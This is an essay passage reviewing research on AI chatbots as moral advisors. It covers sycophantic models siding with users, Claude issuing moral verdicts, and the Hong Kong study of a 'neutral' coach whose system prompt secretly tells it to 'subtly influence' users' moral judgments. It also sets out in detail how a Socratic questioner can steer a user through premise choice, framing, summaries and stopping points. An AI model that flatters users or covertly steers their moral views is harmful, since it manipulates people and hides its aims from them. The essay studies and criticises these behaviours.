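Landes and colleagues did not follow up with their participants but suspect the effects were short-lived. Longer conversations seem to have more effect. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version followed utilitarian principles and the other deontological ones, which treat moral rules as binding even when breaking them would have better results. Participants judged the same dilemmas alone a week before the conversations and again two weeks after.

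The researchers used process dissociation, which measures a person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. In some dilemmas, harming someone would produce the best overall outcome, and in others it would not. Let *a* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first kind of dilemma, and *b* the share she rejects in the second. Her utilitarian inclination, *U* = *b* − *a*, measures how much the consequences change her answer. Her deontological inclination, *D* = *a* / (1 − *U*), measures how often she rejects harm when the consequences don't determine her answer. Someone who rejects 60 percent of the harmful acts in the first kind of dilemma and 90 percent in the second has *U* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

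Each version strengthened the inclination it was built on and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the differences between the two groups were large (*d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and *d* = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination). Two weeks later they were 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the effects carried over to opinions about social and political policies.

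Lyu and colleagues take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the principles. This evidence is weakened by the follow-up's use of dilemmas that participants had already discussed one by one with the model, because some participants may have remembered what they decided or what the model had said. New dilemmas would have tested whether they could apply the principle themselves, which is closer to what philosophers mean by moral understanding. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also reports substantial changes in moral judgment after people read a model's counterarguments, but it did not compare these with counterarguments from a person.

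### Advisors that agree with the user

An advisor can also do harm by confirming whatever the user already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' replies to people seeking advice with replies from humans. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them.

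Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effects of such agreement. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to take their side or not to. When the reply or chatbot took their side, people felt 62 and 43 percent more in the right in the two imagined quarrels, and 25 percent more in the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 and 21 percent in the imagined quarrels and 10 percent in the real conflicts. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people presumably had firmer opinions, but one short conversation still raised their sense of being right by about a point on a seven-point scale.

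No group went without AI, so these figures compare a flattering advisor with one that did not flatter. Some of the gap may come from the non-flattering advisor making people more contrite. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised.

A neutral, machine-like reply had no detectably different influence from a warm one, so Lara's ban on imitating emotions would not have helped. Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply made no detectable difference either. Omissions from the reply may matter more. In the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which covered two of the experiments and 1,604 people, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. A Socratic advisor that always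 asked how the other person saw the quarrel would at least correct this omission.

The preprint also points out that a model can endorse a user's view without saying so. If a user writes that she thinks her sister was being selfish and asks what to do, a model that offers suggestions without questioning that judgment implicitly accepts it. The main results may understate the problem because they did not count such replies as sycophantic. An advisor that only asked her what outcome she wanted would make the same mistake.

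Warning people doesn't seem to help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering version of GPT-4o. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI, and it had no detectable effect on anything. A stronger one added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

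Both of the stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective (*d* between −0.11 and −0.18). Neither made people significantly less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and the results do not quite rule out larger effects. For example, the strongest label could have reduced people's sense of being right by as much as 0.20. So the labels may have helped a little, but they clearly changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of themselves.

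The same separation between trust and influence appeared with Frederick Shields and AdviceAI. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing how the models behave, for example by having them ask questions that help users reason through a situation before validating anything.

### Verdicts in real conversations

None of these experiments measured how often people ask chatbots for moral verdicts in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models classified and summarised the conversations. One category, "value judgment distortion potential", covers users who hand moral judgments over to the model. In a moderate case, the user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong. In a severe case, the user relies on Claude systematically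 for these judgments and might say that they trust only its ethical guidance.

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. These rates are low partly because most people were using Claude for something else, and software development alone accounted for about 40 percent of conversations. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 percent showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. That figure also includes conversations that might give users false beliefs or take decisions out of their hands, so the share involving moral judgments can be no higher. Nobody knows the rate among people who ask a moral question.

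In 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential of the moral kind, Claude most often judged somebody's character or told the user what to do. For instance, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Nearly all of these users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they seldom pushed back. But the researchers selected these conversations because the users were relying on Claude's judgment, which partly explains why so few resisted, so the finding doesn't show that people in general accept a chatbot's moral verdicts.

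The study also measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user adopting a moral judgment at odds with her own values. They could have detected one only if the user had said so in the same conversation, and someone who adopts a chatbot's opinion of her husband may never notice that it wasn't her own. Regret about actions is easier to detect. In 0.018 percent of conversations, users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

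Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Participants in the sycophancy experiments also rated flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A company that trains its advisor on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally teach it to give verdicts and take the user's side.

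## How a questioner can steer without asserting anything

A company could forbid its moral advisor to give verdicts, take the user's side or volunteer facts, and allow it only to ask questions. The advisor could still lead people to a conclusion the company had picked. Some of the reasons are psychological, but one is a gap in the logic of the *elenchus*, Socrates' method of exposing contradictions.

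In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras says that wisdom and temperance are different things. Socrates gets him to agree that folly is the opposite of both, and that nothing has more than one opposite. These claims can't all be true. Socrates asks which one they should give up, then concludes that wisdom and temperance must be the same. Potter, in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, asks what entitles Socrates to that conclusion. Socrates has shown that at least one of the claims is false, but Protagoras could just as well have decided that folly has two opposites.

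The classicist Gregory Vlastos made this problem famous. His solution, which *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020) discusses, was that Socrates relied on further assumptions about what people believe, mainly that anyone who holds a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that contradict it. If that were so, people who got rid of every contradiction would have no false moral beliefs left, and a questioner could mislead them only by stopping too soon. But the assumption is hard to accept, because some of Huckleberry Finn's neighbours could probably have defended slavery without contradicting themselves.

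The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socratic elenchus or refutation* gives a simpler explanation. Socrates probably had no elaborate theory, and everyone present was content to drop the original claim because the ideas that contradicted it seemed so plausible. That is a sensible way to settle a contradiction. As *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003) argues, whether a refutation succeeds then depends on how well justified the other premises are. This method also gives the questioner a good deal of power, because the questioner chooses those premises.

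### One belief and two conflicts

A little probability theory shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose that a father called Daniel sees nothing wrong with paying for a private school, and puts his confidence in this at 0.80. He also believes two other things:

- Parents shouldn't make other children's schooling worse for the sake of their own child (0.90).
- Private schools do make other children's schooling worse, because they take good teachers away from state schools (0.70).

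A questioner draws out these beliefs and asks Daniel whether all three can be true. He sees that they can't. For simplicity, assume that the beliefs were independent before he noticed the conflict, so that becoming certain of one would not have changed his confidence in the others. He was then in effect giving a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.504 to all three being true. Ruling that out leaves a probability of 0.496. Of this, 0.80 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.296 is the probability that private schooling is fine but at least one of the other two beliefs is false. His confidence that private schooling is fine therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.296 / 0.496, or about 0.60.

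In general, if he holds the three beliefs with confidence *b*, *c* and *d*, his confidence in the first falls to *b*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *bcd*).

Suppose the questioner had instead asked about two different beliefs. Daniel thinks that parents shouldn't buy their children an advantage in university admission (0.90) and that private schools give their pupils this advantage (0.95). These beliefs also conflict with his view of private schooling, and the same formula gives 0.80 × (1 − 0.855) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.116 / 0.316, or about 0.37.

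| Belief | Before | After he notices the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| *First conversation* | | |
| Paying for a private school is fine | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Making other children's schooling worse is wrong | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Private schools make other children's schooling worse | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| *Second conversation* | | |
| Paying for a private school is fine | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Buying an advantage in university admissions is wrong | 0.90 | 0.68 |
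| Private schools give this advantage | 0.95 | 0.84 |

After the first conversation, Daniel still thinks private schooling is probably fine, and his belief about teachers has weakened most. After the second, he thinks private schooling is probably wrong. In both conversations, he supplied every belief and reasoned perfectly, and the questioner only pointed out a genuine conflict between his beliefs.

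If the questioner had raised both conflicts, Daniel's confidence would have dropped to about 0.18 (assuming all five beliefs were independent), whichever came first. So a perfect reasoner can still be steered by which questions are asked, though not by their order. Even 0.18 isn't the figure Daniel ought to reach, because nobody has asked him about beliefs that support private schooling, such as that parents may spend their money on their children as they like. Real people don't calculate like this, and Daniel might escape the conflict by qualifying one of his principles. But the example does rule out defending Socratic advisors on the grounds that good reasoning is enough to protect users.

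### Whether Socrates led the slave

Socrates claimed that questions alone could bring out what a person already knew. In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), he tries to prove this to Meno, a young aristocrat, by questioning one of Meno's slaves about geometry. He draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

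The slave says four feet, and Socrates gets him to work out that this would make sixteen square feet. Socrates then asks whether the line must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. The slave agrees and suggests three, which makes nine. When he admits he doesn't know, Socrates draws three more squares beside the first, adds a line from corner to corner of each, and asks whether these lines cut the squares in half. By counting the halves, the slave finds that the square on the diagonal is eight square feet. Socrates asks Meno whether any of the opinions came from someone other than the slave, and Plato has Meno reply, "No, they were all his own."

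The diagonal was Socrates' idea, and most of what the slave contributes in the last stage is "yes" or a small number. Stone (2010), in *On the Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno*, notes that the scholar Roslyn Weiss considers the whole demonstration a "farce". Stone sees nothing unusual in it, since mathematics teachers have always taught by asking leading questions. An exercise that asks students to prove a theorem, for example, also tells them that the theorem is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* accepts that Socrates leads the slave and even shows him the answer in the form of a question, but gives more weight to the fact that the slave works through the reasoning and sees how the answer follows from things he already believed.

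This defence seems right about geometry, mainly because the slave can check what Socrates suggests. He made his second mistake after agreeing that the line was longer than two feet and shorter than four. He naturally said three, so Socrates' question had arguably led him to a wrong answer, but multiplying three by three showed him the error. Daniel has no similar check if a questioner leads him to the view that private schooling is wrong. He can examine the argument again, but he can't measure the result.

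Marshall (2019), in *Socrates' defensible devices in Plato's Meno*, defends Socrates in a different way. Marshall grants that Socrates often hands people ready-made arguments bit by bit, and that this can stop them from thinking for themselves. But Socrates may intend these arguments as starting points. At the end of the *Meno*, he leaves Meno with several new opinions and tells him to convince his host, Anytus, who has been getting angrier throughout the conversation. Meno will have to defend the arguments against somebody who dislikes them, and will probably find that he can't. Marshall suggests that teachers can similarly give a student an attractive argument and then let the rest of the class attack it.

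A classroom has other students who can disagree, but a private conversation with a chatbot includes no third person unless the user seeks one out. Marshall also argues that directing people toward reasons does not impose a foreign standard on them, because everybody wants good reasons for what they believe. That argument justifies leading a student to the reasons for a view, but not preventing the student from ever encountering the reasons against it.

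Meno complains that Socrates is bewitching him. Marshall treats this reaction as a risk of refuting people, since those who can't bear to have been wrong may decide that a clever opponent has tricked them. Sometimes they will be right, and a user who has just lost an argument by answering a series of questions is in a poor position to tell whether they were tricked.

### Other ways to steer

Besides choosing which beliefs to set against each other, a questioner can build an assumption into a question. "What will you do when your colleague fiddles his expenses again?" presupposes that the colleague will do it again, and someone thinking about how she would respond may never ask whether that is likely.

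A 1977 experiment by the psychologist Spiro suggests that passing remarks of this kind can change what people remember. *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change* (Wyer and Albarracín, 2005) describes how participants read a story about an engaged couple who, in some versions, quarrelled badly because the man did not want children. Later in the session, the experimenter casually mentioned that the couple had married and were still happy. Several weeks afterwards, many participants recalled events that were not in the story but would explain the happy ending, even though the experimenter had warned them to report only what the story said. One remembered that the man had changed his mind, and another that the woman had found she couldn't have children.

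A questioner can also steer through summaries. Suppose a user says that she would hate to report her colleague but that somebody ought to stop him. The summary "So you feel that somebody ought to stop him" is accurate but incomplete, and she will probably agree with it. If the next question builds on that summary, the conversation leaves out her reluctance even though nobody has argued against it.

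The order of questions matters too, partly because people may give up whichever belief they are less sure of each time a conflict appears. Another reason is that, according to Wyer and Albarracín, people making a judgment use only a small part of what they know, and favour whatever they have thought about recently or often. The type of question also affects what comes to mind. People tend to look for causes when they consider whether something is likely to happen, and for consequences when they consider whether it would be good or bad. In either case, they are likely to use the first relevant thing they find. Asking how the company could find out will therefore bring different thoughts to mind from asking how bad it would be if it did.

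The two remaining techniques are to demand more proof from one side than the other, and to choose when to stop. Either could easily have redirected Eleanor's conversation about her colleague Martin's false taxi claims, which ended with her deciding to speak to him privately before reporting him.

Suppose the designer wants Eleanor to keep quiet. The advisor asks how she knows that Martin came by bus on all twelve days. Did she see him get off it every time? Could he have taken taxis to visit clients in the afternoon? Has she read the claim form, or did somebody describe it to her? Eleanor can't answer most of this, and she starts to wonder whether she has misjudged him. A careful person would want answers to all of these questions before accusing a colleague. But the advisor never asks how she knows that everyone pads their expenses, although that was the original advisor's first challenge.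 It steers her by questioning her evidence against Martin while letting her excuses for him pass.

If the designer wants Eleanor to report Martin, the advisor can use the original questions word for word up to the comparison with the temp. Eleanor says that she would report the temp, and that the main difference is that she likes Martin. The advisor then asks whether she is ready to decide, at a point when reporting him looks like the only fair thing to do. In the original conversation, the advisor went on to mention what Martin stood to lose, and Eleanor concluded that it would be cruel to get him sacked over £180. The bias comes from leaving out that part of the conversation, so somebody who read the new transcript would find nothing wrong with any of the questions in it.

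Ending a discussion early can steer people because they are often willing to stop. Wyer and Albarracín summarise an account by the psychologist Shelly Chaiken, in which people first apply whatever criterion is quickest and easiest. If that doesn't make them confident enough, they try others until they are or they run out of time. An advisor that has learned to recognise when a user feels confident could end the discussion once the user is confident in the answer the advisor favours.

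Lara reports a definition on which manipulation bypasses a person's capacity for reason, either by exploiting the non-rational side of her psychology or by influencing her decisions in a way that is not obvious to her. An evaluator who looked only for the first kind would probably pass both versions of the advisor, because they give Eleanor sensible questions to think about. Both versions fit the second kind much better, because she can't reason about the questions the advisor has left out and doesn't know they are missing.

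### The Socratic effect and self-persuasion

In 1960, the psychologist William McGuire proposed a reason why questions might cause lasting changes in a person's beliefs even when they tell her nothing new. He thought that people often hold inconsistent beliefs because they never consider them together. If researchers ask about related beliefs one after another, people should notice the inconsistency and adjust at least one of the beliefs. McGuire called this the Socratic effect.

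Psychologists tested it with an equation that says how confident someone should be in a conclusion *C*, given her other beliefs:

*P*(*C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*C* if *A*) + *P*(not *A*) × *P*(*C* if not *A*)

Suppose *A* is "Martin invented the taxi rides" and *C* is "I should report him". Eleanor gives *A* a probability of 0.9. She puts *C* at 0.7 if he did invent the rides and at 0.1 if he didn't. She should therefore put *C* at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If she says 0.3, her beliefs are inconsistent, and under the Socratic effect they should become more consistent when researchers ask her again. In 1972, Rosen and Wyer found this pattern in people who answered the same questions twice, a week apart.

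Later work showed that the order of the questions matters. In a 1976 experiment described by Wyer and Albarracín, people's beliefs became more consistent from the first session to the second only if they had stated the conclusion before the premises. People who began with the premises were already consistent in the first session. One explanation is that a conclusion is easier to change than a premise, so people who had just stated their premises adjusted the conclusion to match before they reported it. People who stated the conclusion first may also have changed it afterward, but this would not have shown until the second session.

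A questioner who wants to steer someone can start with general principles and leave the practical question until last, expecting the person to change their practical judgment to fit the principles. Lara and Deckers's rule that the user speaks first reverses this order, because the user begins by stating what she thinks she should do. But if the second group did change their conclusions later, the rule might only delay the effect.

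Wyer and Albarracín conclude from these studies that merely drawing attention to what people already believe can change their beliefs. They also suggest, more tentatively, that once people have made their beliefs consistent, those beliefs may resist later attempts to change them. If so, someone whom questions had led to a new view might be harder to lead back.

Nobody in these experiments was trying to push beliefs in a chosen direction, and the effect may not be universal, since a study from 2000 found it among Western participants but not Asian ones. Conversations about conspiracy theories also stopped changing people's beliefs when the chatbot could not present counterevidence, which is some evidence that rearranging existing beliefs has little effect on factual questions. Moral questions may be different, since people often already know most of the relevant considerations and are conflicted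 about how to weigh them.

Questions also get people to say things, and people who argue for a position can end up believing it more. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. People find their own reasons more relevant than somebody else's and remember them better. They may also infer their opinions partly from what they hear themselves say. Wyer and Albarracín give the example of a man who speaks in favour of abortion. Listeners will assume that he means it, but less so if they know that his employer holds this view or that somebody is paying him. Wyer and Albarracín suggest that people interpret their own statements in the same way. If Eleanor explains aloud why Martin deserves to lose his job, and nobody has paid or ordered her to, she may well conclude that she believes it.

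This gives some support to Lara's assumption that people are more strongly moved by conclusions they reach through their own effort. The support is indirect because experiments on self-persuasion usually assign people a position to defend, whereas a questioner has to draw the position out of them. And when researchers gave political chatbots the same facts to convey through either questions or arguments, the two methods were about equally persuasive. Any advantage questions gain from self-persuasion is therefore probably small.

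### A neutral coach with hidden instructions

The most direct test of steering moral views through questions comes from the University of Hong Kong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on Doubao, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its system prompt described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and then told it to "subtly influence" how immoral the user thought an event was.

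Fifty-three young adults took part, each in a private room. They read about eight events, one at a time, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a judge taking a case in which the defendant is his friend. They had 13 seconds to rate each event's immorality from 1 to 9. People in an earlier survey had rated all eight events near the middle of that scale. Participants then rated how much punishment the person deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud in Chinese and reading its replies, and rated the event again. For four of the events, they discussed the event with the coach. For the other four, they talked with a second chatbot about something unrelated to morality, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight events once more.

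The participant's first rating determined which way the coach pushed. The coach tried to make her more lenient if she had answered above 5 and stricter if she had answered below 5, and it chose a direction at random if she had answered exactly 5. To make people stricter, its instructions were to bring up considerations such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected. To make them more lenient, it was to raise motives, pressure and the chance to put things right. Either way, it had to present these "through questions" or comparisons and never reveal which way it was pushing.

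Apart from its instructions about direction, the prompt would suit an honest Socratic advisor almost unchanged. The coach first restates the event without judging it and asks the user to describe it in her own words. It asks for the reasons behind her rating, offers a comparison and one or two principles, and sums up what they agree and disagree about. It ends every reply with a question.

| Average rating of immorality (1 to 9) | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
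|---|---|---|---|
| *The 26 people whom the coach pushed both ways* | | | |
| Events where it pushed toward strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Events where it pushed toward leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Events followed by an unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| *All 47 people* | | | |
| Events where it pushed toward leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Events followed by an unrelated chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

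Twenty-one of the 47 rated every event they discussed with the coach 5 or higher, so the figures for strictness come from the other 26. Their ratings rose by 1.25 points straight after the conversation, while the push toward leniency lowered the same people's ratings by about 0.4. Both changes were statistically significant and were still present two weeks later. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the further change after the conversation was not significant in either direction. The standardised effect sizes are less reliable than the point changes, because the largest is given as 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the results.

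These results show that the conversations changed people's ratings, at least for a while, but it is less clear that the steering caused the change. The comparison group talked about cats and dogs, so we can't tell from the experiment how five minutes with a coach that had no hidden goal would have affected the ratings. Someone who had 13 seconds to judge a teacher with a ruler might well change her rating after any thoughtful discussion of the subject.

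The rule for choosing a direction makes this problem worse. The coach always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but ratings would also move that way if the conversation simply led people to see more sides of the question. Neither average crossed the middle of the scale, so the experiment can't distinguish steering from moderation. Teng and colleagues point out that the same individuals became stricter about some events and more lenient about others, but each person's first ratings had determined the direction of the push for each event. If the direction had been random for every event, the coach would have tried to push some high ratings higher still, and the answers would have distinguished the two explanations.

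The main measure of persuasion also does not correct for regression to the mean. For events that people discussed with the coach, Teng and colleagues counted any movement in the coach's direction as positive, so falls from high ratings and rises from low ones added together. For the other events, they used the plain change in the rating, so falls and rises cancelled out. People whose ratings drifted toward the middle would therefore have appeared to follow the coach even if it had no influence.

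Teng and colleagues did run a separate check, dividing the events followed by an unrelated chat into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute chat, while the ratings of events discussed with the coach did, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect. By the follow-up two weeks later, however, the high ratings in the comparison group had fallen significantly and the low ones had risen slightly. The ratings the coach had lowered held steady over the same period, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that its influence lasted, but the gap between the coached and comparison events narrowed. Some of the leniency people showed at the follow-up would probably have appeared without the coach, and the check doesn't show how much.

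The changes did not extend reliably to punishment. When the coach pushed toward strictness, the average punishment rating rose from 3.23 to 3.94 straight after the conversation and to 4.25 at the follow-up. Only the follow-up average differed significantly from the initial one. The push toward leniency made no significant difference. Teng and colleagues note that the prompt mentioned only immorality, and that blaming and punishing are partly separate judgments. Alternatively, some participants may have changed a rating without changing much else in their view of the event, which would be the kind of isolated belief that worried Howell.

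The claim that participants were unaware of the steering has the weakest support. After each conversation, they rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing it was, and they gave the coach and the other chatbot similar ratings. But people can like a chatbot and find it convincing while still noticing that it is trying to steer them. It's also unclear what participants meant by rating a chat about cats as convincing. Asking them directly whether the coach had tried to change their minds would have been more informative. In the eight-week study of covert arguments for and against basic income, researchers asked people how intent the chatbot was on persuading them, and some had noticed.

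Finally, besides asking questions, the coach offered principles and comparisons of its own, and its prompt told it to add "a few key supplementary considerations" that favoured its side. If it asked a participant whether the sleeping pupil might be afraid to come to school again, she may have changed her rating because she had not thought of that. As with deep canvassing, the result therefore doesn't show how much questions alone would have changed anyone's views.

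## What Socratic questioning does when no conclusion is assigned

The Hong Kong experiment did not include a comparison with a questioner that had no hidden goal. The closest thing to that comparison comes from politics. *Beyond argumentation*, released by the Stanford researcher José Ramón Enríquez in October 2025, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 people on disputed American policies. A language model questioned participants about their opinions without taking a side, and people with extreme views became more moderate.

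### Two minutes of questions

Both experiments ran on deliberation.io, an open-source website for public discussion of policy. Administrators build a discussion from ready-made parts, such as surveys, votes on comments and a Socratic dialogue with an AI (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, *DELIBERATION.IO*). In the first experiment, participants debated whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns. The plan, which Braley (2025) registered as *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, was to randomly assign about 300 people to each of five conditions.

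| Condition | What participants did | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an AI's open-ended questions about their own argument | |
| Reflective writing | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Whether thinking alone is enough |
| Emotional regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with an AI that helped them manage those feelings | Whether calming down is enough |
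| Grammar correction | Had an AI correct their writing without commenting on its content | Whether using an AI is enough |
| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load | Whether a pause is enough |

The Socratic model gave no answers or opinions, and mostly prompted people to spell out the arguments for their own position. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) adds that the model brought in no outside information. The conversations were very short, averaging about two minutes according to the plan.

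The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than reflective writing, emotional regulation or grammar correction did. The comparison with reflective writing may slightly overstate its effect, because writing out the case for one's own side can make a person more extreme. The comparison with grammar correction is less likely to have this problem. According to the registry, the researchers registered their plan on 26 February 2025 and ran the experiment from 6 to 28 February, so they may have collected some of the data before registering.

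The second experiment, with a planned 4,000 people, compared the Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. The donations are useful evidence because someone who only wanted to please the researchers could do so more cheaply by moving a slider. But the experiment had no reflective writing group, so it can't show whether questions work better than other ways of getting people to think about these issues.

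Opinions moved most on abortion, where Democrats and Republicans already agreed most. The effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, easily swayed by cues from political elites, and rarely in contact with the other party. The larger effect among people with little contact has an innocent explanation, since someone who rarely talks to opponents has more to gain from imagining what they would say. The other two characteristics are more worrying, because unsure and easily swayed people are also the easiest for a questioner to steer.

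After a month, only some of the effects remained. People's opinions on issues they hadn't discussed changed little. If the dialogue had taught people a general habit of examining their views, it should have had some effect on those opinions too.

### More perspectives, but no better arguments

The two main outcomes in the registered plan were movement from an extreme position toward the middle and the thoughtfulness of each participant's main comment, which people and a language model would rate from 0 to 6 for clarity, coherence and depth. Enríquez analyzed the conversations and linked the moderation to participants considering more alternative perspectives. He found no sign that it came from better arguments.

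This result is slightly odd, because the model had asked people to support their own views, and research on self-persuasion suggests that doing so should have made them more convinced. Perhaps people who try to defend a view to a patient listener start to anticipate objections, or find that they have less to say than they expected. A 2013 experiment by the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues offers some support for the second possibility. People who had to explain step by step how a policy would work found that they understood it less well than they had thought, and their opinions became less extreme. But Enríquez's participants gave reasons for their views rather than explaining how something works.

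The lack of better arguments is disappointing for anyone who hopes that a Socratic advisor will improve its users' logic, but it isn't conclusive. By the plan's estimate, a comparison between two conditions in the first experiment could have missed an improvement of half a point on the six-point scale (*d* of about 0.22). Two-thirds of the participants could also earn a bonus or a lottery ticket if their argument ranked in the top quarter, so people in every condition had a reason to argue well. The second experiment was much larger and had a better chance of detecting an improvement.

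The score also doesn't measure whether a person asks if the other side is right, which is part of good reasoning. A lawyer can write a clear, coherent and deep brief without ever asking that. Someone who began to ask it may have reasoned better in a way that a rating of her comment would not show.

Participants felt equally in control of their opinions in every condition, which Enríquez takes as a sign that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. The result suggests that nobody felt pressured, but participants could still have been influenced without realising it, as many readers of ChatGPT's advice about the trolley problem were.

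### Whether moderation is itself a direction

Enríquez and colleagues present moderation as a benefit of democratic discussion. They say people move toward "more moderate, considered positions" because they meet other perspectives and have to justify their own, not because anyone pressures them to conform. They also hold that AI should not pressure people toward particular conclusions. These two commitments are compatible only if the middle is not a particular conclusion, but for an individual user it looks very much like one. If she starts at +5 on a scale from −5 to +5, the designer can predict which way the conversation will move her, just as the first rating determined which way the Hong Kong coach pushed.

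Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, object to treating such movement as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration after a short conversation with an AI may have reconsidered, or she may have given in to social influence, grown tired of the conversation, or deferred to a system that seemed authoritative. The rating is the same in each case, so a designer who aims for lower ratings "risks treating weakened conviction as epistemic improvement".

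Enríquez's comparison conditions answer part of this objection. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because two minutes is not long and the other chatbots took up people's time too. Deference is harder to rule out. The model never stated an opinion, but people who are repeatedly asked to justify themselves may conclude that the questioner disagrees. The effects were also larger among people who follow cues from elites, which fits this explanation well.

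Moderation is also poor evidence for an effect of Socratic questioning in particular, because plain argument produces it too. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat with a bot about a polarised topic, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, or about something non-political. People held less extreme views after talking to a bot that argued firmly against them than after a non-political chat. When the bot also accepted other views and asked questions, participants felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them. That warmth may matter more for a divided society than a change in opinion, and the two don't always occur together. Argyle (2025) found that persuasive messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and less consistent effects on their willingness to treat political opponents fairly.

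The meaning of a scale's midpoint also depends on the statement being rated. One American in a discussion of police technology opposed scanning faces live in public, which they called "too wide a dragnet", but supported searching footage with a warrant after a crime. That is a compromise by most standards, but on a scale that measured only support for live scanning, the same person could appear to be an extreme opponent. A chatbot that moved them to the midpoint would have replaced a considered compromise with indifference.

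Sometimes one end of the scale is right. In Huckleberry Finn's Missouri, a person who was certain that slavery was wrong would have become more moderate by becoming less sure. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues make a related point about disagreements such as abortion, where several coherent moral outlooks support opposite answers and there is no principled position halfway between them. They therefore designed their prototype, CONSIDER, to clarify users' values by disagreeing with them, and they don't count convergence as success.

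The best reply is that groups have to make decisions together. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues accept that when opinions are very far apart, there may be too little common ground for a legislature to compromise. A citizen who softens her position on voter ID may make possible an agreement that both sides prefer to deadlock. This is a good reason to value moderation in a public consultation, provided the organisers tell people that moderation is a goal. It is a much weaker reason in a private conversation about what is right. Eleanor doesn't have to negotiate with anyone about whether to eat meat, and half-believing that it is wrong would not obviously be better than believing or rejecting it.

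In July 2025, Washington, D.C. became the first American city to use deliberation.io, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If a city put residents through a Socratic dialogue before consulting them on a proposal, it might hear fewer strong objections. This would benefit the officials who proposed it, whether or not they had planned it.

Whether moderation counts as steering depends on whether the designer aims for it. If people become less extreme because they have thought about the other side, and the designer would have been just as happy if they had become more convinced, the designer has not favoured the middle. But if the designer tests several prompts and keeps the one that moderates people most, moderation has become the goal, even if no prompt mentions it.

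### A questioner with orders not to moderate

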